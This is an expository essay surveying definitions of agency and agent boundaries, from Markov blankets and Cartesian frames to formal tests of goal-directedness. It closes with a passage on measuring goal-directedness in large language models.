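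Wentworth applies this to agents. The summary of the agent that matters to distant things is its action, and the summary of distant things that matters to the agent is its observation. For example, the number on a laptop's screen can affect someone across the room, but the voltages in its transistors have no noticeable effect on them. The separation between agent and environment exists only in this simplified description, not in a complete account of the atoms.

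This makes the choice between the lens, the sensor and the wire less important, because all three carry much the same information about the weather and moving the boundary from one to another hardly changes the summary. On the output side, Wentworth places the boundary around whatever the agent assumes it controls when it plans, so a driver can count the car as part of herself while driving it. His account also implies that an agent may not know its own observations exactly, because they are summaries of the environment and noise may distort them before they reach the agent.

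The proposal works best for things that are some distance apart. If an anvil lands on the robot's memory chip, there is no noisy gap between them, and the exact point of impact may determine what the robot remembers. The separation also holds for stars, so it is not unique to agents.

### Information that lasts

*The information theory of individuality* (2020), by David Krakauer and colleagues, looks for individuals in time. In this theory, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. If S is the system now, S′ is the system a moment later and E is its environment now, we can compare

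I(S′; S) and I(S′; S | E)

The first is how much the system's present state helps us predict its future state. The second is how much it still helps once we know the state of the environment. A thin metal sheet takes on the temperature of the air almost at once. Its temperature now helps to predict its temperature in a minute, but only because the air will still be about as warm. Once we know the air temperature, the sheet's own temperature adds almost nothing to the prediction. By contrast, the courier robot's current list of parcels predicts the next version of the list even if we know everything about the streets.

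Krakauer and colleagues use quantities like these to distinguish organisms, colonies and systems driven mostly by their environment. On this view, individuality comes in degrees and doesn't require a membrane, so an ant colony or a culture could count as an individual. A hard disk could also score highly, because it carries a great deal of information into the future, even though it doesn't act on any of it.

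### Agents that move

Abram Demski objects that agents' boundaries are not Markov blankets, because agents move. A blanket is a fixed set of variables in a causal graph. Suppose the variables describe what is at each place in a city at each time, and a randomly changing traffic light sends a robot left or right. The variables for the left-hand road describe the robot if it goes left and empty tarmac if it goes right, so no fixed set of variables describes exactly the robot in both cases.

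Demski has since acknowledged that the objection may fail if the blanket's variables don't have to belong to the causal graph. For example, we could use the variable "the state of the robot's casing, wherever the robot is". But to define that variable, we would first need a way to pick out the robot. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is one way to do this, because it infers the labels and the behaviour of the object together.

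Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, had already concluded that agents are not sets of variables. He asked how agents can exist in a universe with the same physical laws everywhere. His candidates are patterns that extend through space and time. A pattern consists of particular values of variables at particular places and times, so different patterns can occur in different histories, and a pattern can move.

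Biehl's test is that every part of a pattern must make every other part more probable. An observer divides the pattern into parts and calculates

log [p(whole pattern) / product of p(each part)]

for every possible division. The lowest result measures how well the pattern holds together. Suppose the robot's left wheel is at a certain spot with probability 0.1, its right wheel is next to that spot with probability 0.1, and both are true with probability 0.09. Dividing the pair gives log₂(0.09/0.01), or about 3.2 bits, so the wheels belong together. Now add a cloud that is overhead half the time, whatever the wheels do. Separating the cloud from the wheels gives log₂(0.045/0.045) = 0, so the three things don't form an entity.

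The method also deals with collisions by evaluating a pattern across all its time steps at once, which removes the need to match objects from one step to the next. If we look for objects separately at each step, we may not know which glider is which after two collide in the Game of Life. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's 2013 version of the Markov blanket. However, an exact calculation is not feasible for large systems, and Biehl's worked examples have only two variables, each with two possible values.

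Soap bubbles also pass the test, so Biehl treats being an entity as only the first requirement for being an agent. An agent must also perceive, act and pursue goals. Biehl formally defines perception and action but leaves goals for later work. He expects that work to depend on identifying entities over time, because we can't tell what goal a series of actions serves unless we know that the same entity performed them.

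## Is the boundary a choice of description?

Statistical methods often find several reasonable boundaries for the same system, or need someone to propose one first. We could instead accept that many boundaries are possible and study how they relate. In 2020, Scott Garrabrant developed a framework for this called Cartesian frames, in which drawing a line between agent and environment is one way of describing a set of possible worlds.

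### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set of worlds W as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that gives the world a · e that results when the agent takes option a and the environment is in state e. A world may be a detailed description of everything that happens or something much coarser, such as how much the agent likes the outcome.

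Their example is a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. The seaside road has a good view when it is sunny but makes her late when it rains. The highway always gets her there on time. The numbers measure how much she likes each result.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This describes only what the driver could bring about. It resembles the table for an expected-utility calculation but has no probabilities and no rule for choosing.

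Suppose she discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather, which adds a row to the table. A "morphism" relates the old frame to the new one. If the second frame has options B, states F and function ⋆, a morphism consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. The function g translates the first agent's options into the second's, while h translates the second environment's states back into the first's. Here g matches each of the two old roads with itself, and h does the same for each kind of weather. The equation holds because, for example, taking the seaside road in the sun gives 7 in both tables. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the old table has no 6 to match the country road.

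Two rows with the same entries count as the same option. If the highway had two equally good lanes, a table with a row for each lane would describe the same decision as a table with one row for the highway. Frames that match once we delete duplicate rows and columns are "biextensionally equivalent". Which rows and columns are duplicates depends on how finely we describe the worlds. If someone likes apples and oranges equally, and the worlds record only her enjoyment, a column in which she is offered an apple duplicates one in which she is offered an orange.

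Every frame also has a "dual", which swaps the agent and the environment by turning rows into columns. In the dual of the driver's frame, the weather is the agent and has three options, and the driver's choice of road is the state of its environment.

### What an agent can ensure, control and observe

In Garrabrant's original posts, an agent can ensure a property of the world if one of its options produces that property in every state of the environment. It can prevent the property if one of its options rules it out in every state. It controls the property if it can do both. The driver can ensure that she arrives on time by taking the highway. She can't prevent it, because the seaside road delays her only when it rains, so she doesn't control whether she is on time.

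These definitions don't require us to decide where an agent's output begins. We would have to draw the courier robot's boundary to say whether its action was a movement along the road or an electrical command. But if the robot can ensure that a parcel arrives, it can do so under either description.

An agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that works like the first when the property holds and like the second when it doesn't. The driver can't observe whether it is sunny, because each of her options sends her down the same road in all weathers. If she could look out of the window before choosing, the original table would have two more rows:

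| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside if sunny, otherwise highway | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway if sunny, otherwise seaside | 1 | 5 | 5 |

"Observing" in this sense means being able to make a choice depend on something, whether or not the agent has a sensor. An agent can't observe anything that it controls. The driver controls whether she takes the seaside road. If she could also observe it, she would need an option that put her on the highway if she was on the seaside road and on the seaside road if she wasn't, which is impossible. The definition also has the odd consequence that an agent with only one option observes everything, because it can always follow the policy "if it is sunny do this, otherwise do the same".

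The boundary can also change over time. Suppose each of the agent's options is a complete plan for playing White in a game of chess. White can't observe Black's first move in this frame, because White's first move comes earlier and can't depend on it. If we count White's first move as part of the environment, the remaining agent can observe Black's first move. As the game goes on, we can keep moving White's past choices into the environment, so that the agent controls less and observes more.

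### Teams and their members

Suppose two robots stand behind a heavy crate that moves only if both of them push. The possible worlds are "moves" and "stays". If the team is the agent, nothing relevant is left in the environment, and the frame has a single column:

| Team's option | Result |
|---|---|
| Both push | Moves |
| Only the first pushes | Stays |
| Only the second pushes | Stays |
| Neither pushes | Stays |

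If the first robot is the agent, the second belongs to its environment:

| First robot's option | Second robot pushes | Second robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Moves | Stays |
| Wait | Stays | Stays |

The team controls whether the crate moves. The first robot can prevent it from moving but can't ensure that it moves. The crate and the robots are the same in both tables, and only the boundary has changed.

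Let x be the first robot's choice, y the second robot's choice and z the state of everything else, and let f(x, y, z) be the resulting world. In the team's frame, the agent's option is the pair (x, y) and the environment is z. In the first robot's frame, the agent's option is x and the environment is (y, z). Garrabrant and colleagues call the first robot a "multiplicative subagent" of the team. An "additive subagent" has the same environment as the larger agent but fewer options, like the driver after she commits to avoiding the country road. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020), Garrabrant summarizes the difference by saying that additive subagents have fewer options, while multiplicative subagents have less refined ones.

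One definition covers both kinds of subagent, those that result from a commitment and those that are members of a team. An agent is a subagent of another if we can describe it as playing a game whose outcome is the option that the larger agent takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every such relationship combines a commitment and a division into team members, although either step may be trivial. For example, a sales department may be one team member in a company that has already committed to ruling out some products.

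Suppose the crate has a brake that may be on. Once we delete the duplicates, the team's frame and the first robot's frame are identical. Each agent has one option that moves the crate under the right conditions and another that leaves it where it is. The team needs only the brake to be off, while the robot also needs its partner to push. The frames would differ again if the worlds recorded who pushed. We may therefore be unable to tell from a frame over coarse worlds whether it describes a team or one of its members.

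### Boundaries and frames

Cartesian frames help us compare boundaries that someone has already drawn, but they don't tell us which systems are agents. Rohin Shah, who summarised the framework for a newsletter, warned readers not to expect a way of finding agents inside a neural network. The dual of the driver's frame treats the weather as an agent that chooses between rain and sun. It is as good a frame as the original, though nobody thinks the weather makes choices. The framework assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work.

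Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, distinguishes two ways of dividing the world, partly in response to Andrew Critch's work on leaky boundaries. A boundary divides objects into those inside the agent and those outside. A frame, in the slightly stricter sense he uses there, divides the state of the world into two independent parts.

Two lamps that can each be on or off have four possible states between them. A boundary could put the first lamp inside and the second outside, which gives a frame whose two parts are the state of the first lamp and the state of the second. Another frame uses the state of the first lamp and whether the two lamps match. Each combination of these still picks out exactly one of the four states, but no boundary corresponds to this frame, because "whether the lamps match" isn't one of the lamps.

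Garrabrant prefers frames because some of the things he wants to study have no definite physical location. His examples are genes, memes, algorithms, and organisms whose environment predicts them. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, how the agent decides affects both its own choice and the predictor's forecast, so a boundary around the agent's body would leave out part of its influence.

He also allows for "thick" boundaries, which belong to both the inside and the outside, as a cell's membrane might. Once we fix the state of a thick boundary, the inside and the outside must be able to vary independently. This resembles the condition for a Markov blanket, but it concerns which combinations of inside and outside states are possible rather than how probable they are.

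Critch replied that he wanted the word "boundary" to cover social boundaries too, which are hard to express as divisions between particles. Garrabrant agreed and said he wasn't happy with his own terms. Another commenter thought Garrabrant was looking for a general language, while Critch was looking for a condition that a system must meet to contain an agent. A third added that a theory of agents shouldn't apply to a system in thermal equilibrium, such as a gas at the same temperature throughout, though a general language should be able to describe one. This seems right. We can easily frame the left half of the gas as an agent and the right half as its environment, so the existence of a frame isn't evidence that a system contains an agent.

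### Is agency itself relative to a frame?

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose three conditions that would exclude the gas in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, it must be the active party in its interactions with them, and it must regulate this activity according to norms. They find that even simple precursors of living cells can meet these conditions. They define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

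In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) adapt this account into four conditions. They argue that we must make a further commitment before we can tell whether a system meets any of them.

| Condition | What an observer must settle first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the boundary runs | A person using a stick, which may or may not count as part of her |
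| Source of action | Which causal variables to consider | A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| Goals | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C |
| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule whose output depends on its input |

Together, these commitments form what Abel and colleagues call a reference frame. It is broader than a Cartesian frame, which covers only options, states and results. They describe the commitments as arbitrary and conclude that a system can be an agent relative to one reference frame but not another. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition and a proof to later work.

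Only the claim about goals states that the choice is arbitrary. The other three support the weaker conclusion that different choices are possible and can lead to different answers. Two of these describe the choices as "plausible", which suggests that some choices are not.

A quantity can depend on a reference frame without being arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, her speed is 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and we can convert one into the other. Similarly, the function f implies both that the team controls whether the crate moves and that the first robot doesn't. These statements are compatible because they are about different agents. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a boundary may just be choosing which system to ask about, but reply that their case also rests on the other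 conditions.

The same applies to adaptivity. Suppose the courier robot always takes the tunnel when the bridge is jammed. It adapts its route to the traffic but doesn't change its rule for choosing one. People who disagree about whether the robot is "adaptive" no longer disagree once they specify whether they mean its route or its rule.

Goals are harder, because here the observers disagree about the same system. One may say that the broken thermostat aims at 20°C, and another that it has no aim. Both descriptions fit everything the thermostat does, so we need a standard for which goals are meaningful.

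*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to a frame, which an observer sets by choosing a level of detail, a length of time, and what counts as outside the system. Once the frame is set, the definition gives a definite answer. The system is an agent if it can keep itself within safe limits, stays recognisably the same thing over that time, and can affect the outside through its actions. On this account, the choices specify which description of the world the question is about, so they aren't an arbitrary effect of the observer. Two observers who make the same choices should therefore agree, but the definition doesn't settle which choices to make.

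### Boundaries that the system draws

Another reply draws on the older account. According to Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to define its own boundary. If another agent had to draw it, we would have to ask who drew that agent's boundary, and so on without end. A cell defines its boundary by rebuilding its membrane, whether or not anyone is watching, but a person doesn't rebuild her stick. Abel and colleagues dropped the requirement and described the boundary as something we choose, so part of the frame-dependence they found comes from that change.

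This reply works well for cells but less well as a general test. A flame also helps to sustain itself, so someone still has to decide how much self-maintenance is enough. The courier robot doesn't produce its own casing, so it would fail the test however well it planned. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still defends the view that agents are a distinct kind of thing in nature. He argues that self-sustaining systems have their own form of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

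Ohmura and colleagues try to express part of this view in mathematics. They object that an observer can predict what a system does without knowing which mechanism causes it. In their model, a higher level containing states such as beliefs and desires has its own laws and steers the physical level through feedback, so an action starts inside the system regardless of what an observer thinks. But they set aside the question of how a system determines its own boundary, and their account of how actions start assumes the distinction between system and environment.

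*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also calls for evidence about mechanisms, because systems with very different insides can behave alike. It adds that boundaries are often fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system operates inside another. Examining mechanisms may therefore help identify goals and the source of action, but an investigator must still decide where to look.

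### Choosing a frame by its predictions

Virgo and colleagues, whose regulator theorem covers doorstops, suggest three ways to reduce the observer's role. Researchers could study every possible division into agent and environment, score the divisions, or look for biological reasons to prefer some of them. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could score a frame by how well it helps us predict or explain behaviour. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

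Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, apply this test to groups. They count a group as one agent if a model that treats it as a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone intervenes. Anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so to rule out such trivial cases they also require an agent's policy to change in at least some altered circumstances. The broken thermostat fails this requirement because it sets 20°C whatever happens.

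They also prove that redescribing a group can't always turn it into an agent. Suppose each member's policy stays fixed whatever changes elsewhere, and a simpler description of the group keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. If that description also correctly captures the effects of interventions, the group is at most a trivial agent under it.

The researchers tested the approach in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences and used a model with five national agents to predict the results. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay as it was before the change.

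| Voting rule | Baseline's error | Error with countries as agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | 9% higher |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule picks the level with the greatest total benefit to the voters and charges them for the effect of their votes on others. In the simulation, each citizen's utility was

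aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for the world, and a, b and d vary between citizens. Adding up these utilities gives a function of the same form, so a country using this rule does act as if it were maximising a single utility function. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen chosen by lot decides, and treating the country as an agent made the predictions worse.

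The boundary was around a country's citizens each time, but describing the country as an agent worked under only two of the rules. So whether a frame is useful depends on the system as well as the observer. However, Jørgensen and colleagues had already chosen the variables, the form of the countries' utility functions and what counted as rational. They also give a case in which a group is an agent under one notion of rationality but not another. Their test can rule out a frame, but it can't cover every frame that someone might have proposed.

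A frame's usefulness also depends on who is using it and for what. Someone who could track every molecule in the courier robot could predict its route without treating it as an agent. The rest of us may predict its deliveries well using a frame that ignores its body, but those predictions would fail if an anvil landed on the robot. Two frames may also work equally well, as the team's frame and the first robot's frame do for the crate.

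Even so, people largely agree about which things are agents. Nearly everyone counts humans as agents and rocks as non-agents. Wentworth (2023), in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, compares this agreement to the crab-like body, which evolved several times in separate lineages. The separate lineages explain why the animals differ, but not why they look so alike. Similarly, treating agency as only a way of modelling things explains why people sometimes disagree about it, but not why they mostly agree. He suggests that people recognise a structure in the world because recognising it helps with a wide variety of goals.

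One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that agency isn't subjective. People once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and it turned out to be something definite. The commenter expected "agency" to split into several concepts that each contribute to our sense that something is an agent. A thermostat might then be a borderline case because it has only some of the features. Observers could agree about which ones it has and still disagree about what to call it.

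## How can one test whether a system is an agent?

Dennett's intentional stance, which he set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971), suggests a simple test. We work out what a system should do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have, then check whether it does that. We could instead predict what it will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of (the physical stance), or from what its designer meant it to do (the design stance).

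The intentional stance works well for a chess computer. A good player can often predict its next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, while hardly anyone could predict the move from its circuits. The stance also works for a thermostat. In Philosophy Now, Dennett describes a thermostat as "wanting" to maintain a certain temperature and regularly updating its "belief" about the current one. If successful prediction is enough to make a system an agent, then a thermostat is an agent.

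### Is there more to agency than successful prediction?

Dennett uses the term "intentional system" for anything to which we can successfully apply the intentional stance. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him as saying that this success is a practical matter and doesn't depend on whether the object really has beliefs.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. On the realist view, it is like being infected with a virus, an internal fact that other people can only guess at. On the other view, which he calls interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett tries to keep part of each view, arguing that beliefs are objective but that only someone who uses the intentional stance can detect them.

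He illustrates this with a prediction contest, which the course page *The intentional stance* reproduces. A Martian predicts a driver's movements by calculating the physics of everything involved. An Earthling assumes that the driver, who has stopped at a shop for a bottle, will drive on to the house. Both are right, but the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian. The driver would have arrived by many different physical routes, and the Martian, having calculated only one, can't tell from it what all the routes have in common.

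In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition" for using the intentional stance, which requires that describing a system by its goals show what its behaviors have in common when a description of its mechanism does not. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. The phrase "seeking food" captures what all these cases share, which a physiological description is unlikely to do. A thermostat seems to fail the condition because the same mechanism closes the switch every time, so a description of that mechanism already covers every case.

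*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing a system as an agent is useful, this is at least good evidence that it is one. That seems right for situations where we have tested the description. One commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, a forum post about Dennett, points out that the description may fail elsewhere. Even if we have predicted an AI system well in every case so far, none of those cases involved human extinction, so they give little reason to trust a prediction that the system would cause it.

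### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. The observer starts with a record of what a system sensed and did. Some hypotheses describe the system as a device, with rules that map its inputs directly to its outputs. Others describe it as an agent that usually takes the best action for some goal but sometimes makes mistakes. Let D be the average probability of the recorded actions under the device hypotheses, and G the average under the agent hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability. If the observer starts with no preference between devices and agents, Bayes' rule gives

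P(agent | record) = G / (G + D)

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world bases each move on its previous move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. The table shows −ln D and −ln G, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
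|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The difference for the straight route is 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The odds for the clumsy route to the blue balloon are higher, at nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the triangle that changed direction, the device description scored higher unless the agent hypotheses allowed for a change of goal.

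The results depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. We could say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but the observer's list of possible goals included only balloons. The calculation allows only two options, agent or device, so it gave the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device, even though neither kind of description predicted it well.

Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case between a device and an agent, because the rule "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the set point". Suppose both descriptions predict every switch, and each extra bit of length halves a description's prior probability. If the rule takes 20 bits and the goal takes 21, the odds are 2 to 1 that the thermostat is a device. Writing the descriptions in another programming language could reverse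 these odds.

Agents are also harder to distinguish from devices if the device hypotheses include every computer program. One of those programs works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so describing an agent as a device takes only the extra bits for that program, which limits how strongly any record can favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then everything may look like an agent unless the goals carry an extra penalty too.

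The clearest agent among the informal examples is a network from the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. As with a chess program, stating its goal takes far fewer words than describing its mechanism.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a test like that of Orseau and colleagues can mistake a lucky fit for agency, because it considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues also object that when a system has only two possible actions, its behaviour can already be described so briefly that referring to a goal could not shorten the description.

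They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

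0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. An experimenter can now change either the cheese or the ice.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse slips to the wrong side with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to choosing left after either change, provided it can find out about the change, for example through many trials under the new conditions. If the experimenter moved the cheese just once, without the mouse knowing, even a perfectly rational mouse would go the wrong way.

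The experimenter can make further changes to find out what the mouse wants. One is to make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse should also stop responding to changes in where the cheese is, which would show that it had been responding because of what its choice could bring about.

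Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct if, among other things, every agent always chooses optimally and the experimenter can alter how every variable depends on the others. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes, which is one way agency can depend on a frame. If the experimenter left out the cheese, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as its goal. When a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm treats them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake.

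An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Most policies learned by reinforcement learning also fail once training has ended and the policy is fixed. But designers who knew about the rewired heater would have built a different thermostat, and training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. So the thermostat passes if the system being tested includes its design process, and the policy passes if the system includes its training.

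Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is a fair point about training, but counting that process as part of the system also allows almost every manufactured object to pass the test, because its designers would have made it differently if they had expected it to have different effects. For example, a chair and its designer pass when considered together, even though the designer would pass without the chair.

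Some frozen policies may pass the test even without their training process. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because we can tell them what has changed. We can also tell a language model. If we say in a prompt that two buttons have swapped functions and the model presses the other one, it has adapted although its weights are fixed.

### Consistent beliefs and optimal actions

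Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from what happens inside the system. They assume that the observer knows its internal states, how each input changes them and which output each state produces. The observer then proposes an interpretation, which assigns a belief to each internal state and a goal to the system as a whole. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

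- When an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that input.
- The output in each state must be the best action for the goal, given that state's belief.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. The observer interprets this number as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 and not 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. According to the interpretation, the machine's next action leaves the hidden variable at 1 with a probability of 0.45. The machine then receives an input that has a probability of 0.9 if the variable is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives

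(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

and the machine's number does change to 0.648. The observer has to check this for every state and input, and then check the actions.

The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. An agent can have a completely wrong model of its environment and still reason correctly from that model. In the original form of the free energy principle, by contrast, the beliefs that an observer attributes to a system come from the system's actual surroundings.

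A simple thermostat passes this test. Its "on" state can stand for the belief that the room is cold, and its "off" state for the belief that it is warm. Its goal can be to keep the room near the set point, and its model can be that heaters warm rooms. If someone rewired the heater, nothing inside the thermostat would change, so it would still pass, but with a false belief about heaters.

Unless we restrict the interpretations, though, every deterministic machine passes. We can let the hidden variable be a copy of the machine's internal state, so that its beliefs are always certain and always update correctly. We can then define the goal as doing whatever the machine does in that state. This is the familiar objection that everything maximises something. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the pair of a system and an interpretation, not to the system alone, so silly interpretations don't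 make their definition inconsistent. But someone testing whether a machine is an agent still needs a way to rule them out.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random.

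They also use a mouse, but this one can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and each is equally likely. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The observer considers a whole range of hypothetical mice that want the cheese, from very unreliable to perfect. Each is as random as possible for its level of success, so the observer assumes nothing about it except how well it does. The hypothetical mouse that predicts best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is

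0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The real mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would get 0.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, the score is the highest that the system gets for any goal on a list, or for any utility function of certain variables. A system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, though it does in some earlier methods.

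MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where wind could blow the agent towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they kept the agent optimal but enlarged the goal area, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When the algorithm could choose the goal, the score stayed high even with a large area, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares, as if only those were its goal.

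An ordinary thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping the room near its set point, as long as switching the heater always makes a difference. It would get the same score if someone rewired the heater so that the thermostat made the worst choice every time, because the measure counts reliably doing the worst as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

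The score also depends on which variables the observer chooses. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the target, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The rock would also get the maximum score if an observer listed its size as a decision and the flow of water as the target. A system can also score low because the observer left out the variable its goal is about.

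*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares policies that pursue rewards with policies sampled at random. If the two groups differ, goal-directed policies may have recognisable internal features that random ones lack.

### Where the tests disagree

The rewired heater separates the four tests most clearly.

| Test | What the observer must supply | Ordinary thermostat | After someone rewires the heater |
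|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | The system's inputs and outputs, possible devices and goals, prior probabilities | Borderline | Device, unless the goals include moving away from the set point |
| Kenton and colleagues | The variables, and ways to change how they affect one another | Not an agent without its designer | No response to the change, which is why it fails |
| Biehl and Virgo | The boundary, the internal workings and an interpretation | Passes | Passes, with a false belief |
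| MacDermott and colleagues | Decisions, targets or goals, and access to the environment | Maximum score | Maximum score, or the lowest possible with a sign |

All four require someone to have already separated the system from its environment, at least by specifying which variables are its inputs or decisions.

The two tests also give different results for the AlphaGo network. Orseau and colleagues count it as an agent because its moves are easy to explain by a goal. Under the causal definition, the frozen network is not an agent when considered apart from its training, because it would keep playing the same moves if someone changed the rules so that the winner lost. The first test is enough for predicting the network's next game of ordinary Go, but predicting what it would do under new rules requires the second.

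If an agent is a system that selects its actions based on their expected effects, the causal test comes closest to checking for agency. But it doesn't check how a system adapts. A mouse that repeated whatever had brought it cheese before would also switch sides after enough trials, without predicting anything. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* argues more generally that inferring agency only from behaviour is circular, because we then define agency as that behaviour.

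*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. The paper is right that no single score can measure it without assumptions. But once we have specified the heater, the thermostat and the change, anyone can check whether the thermostat responds.

### Measurements on language models

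A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices. A weak model can score 1 by using its abilities fully. A thermostat presumably would too, because it always does as much as it can.

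To estimate what full use of a model's abilities would achieve, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to arrange blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

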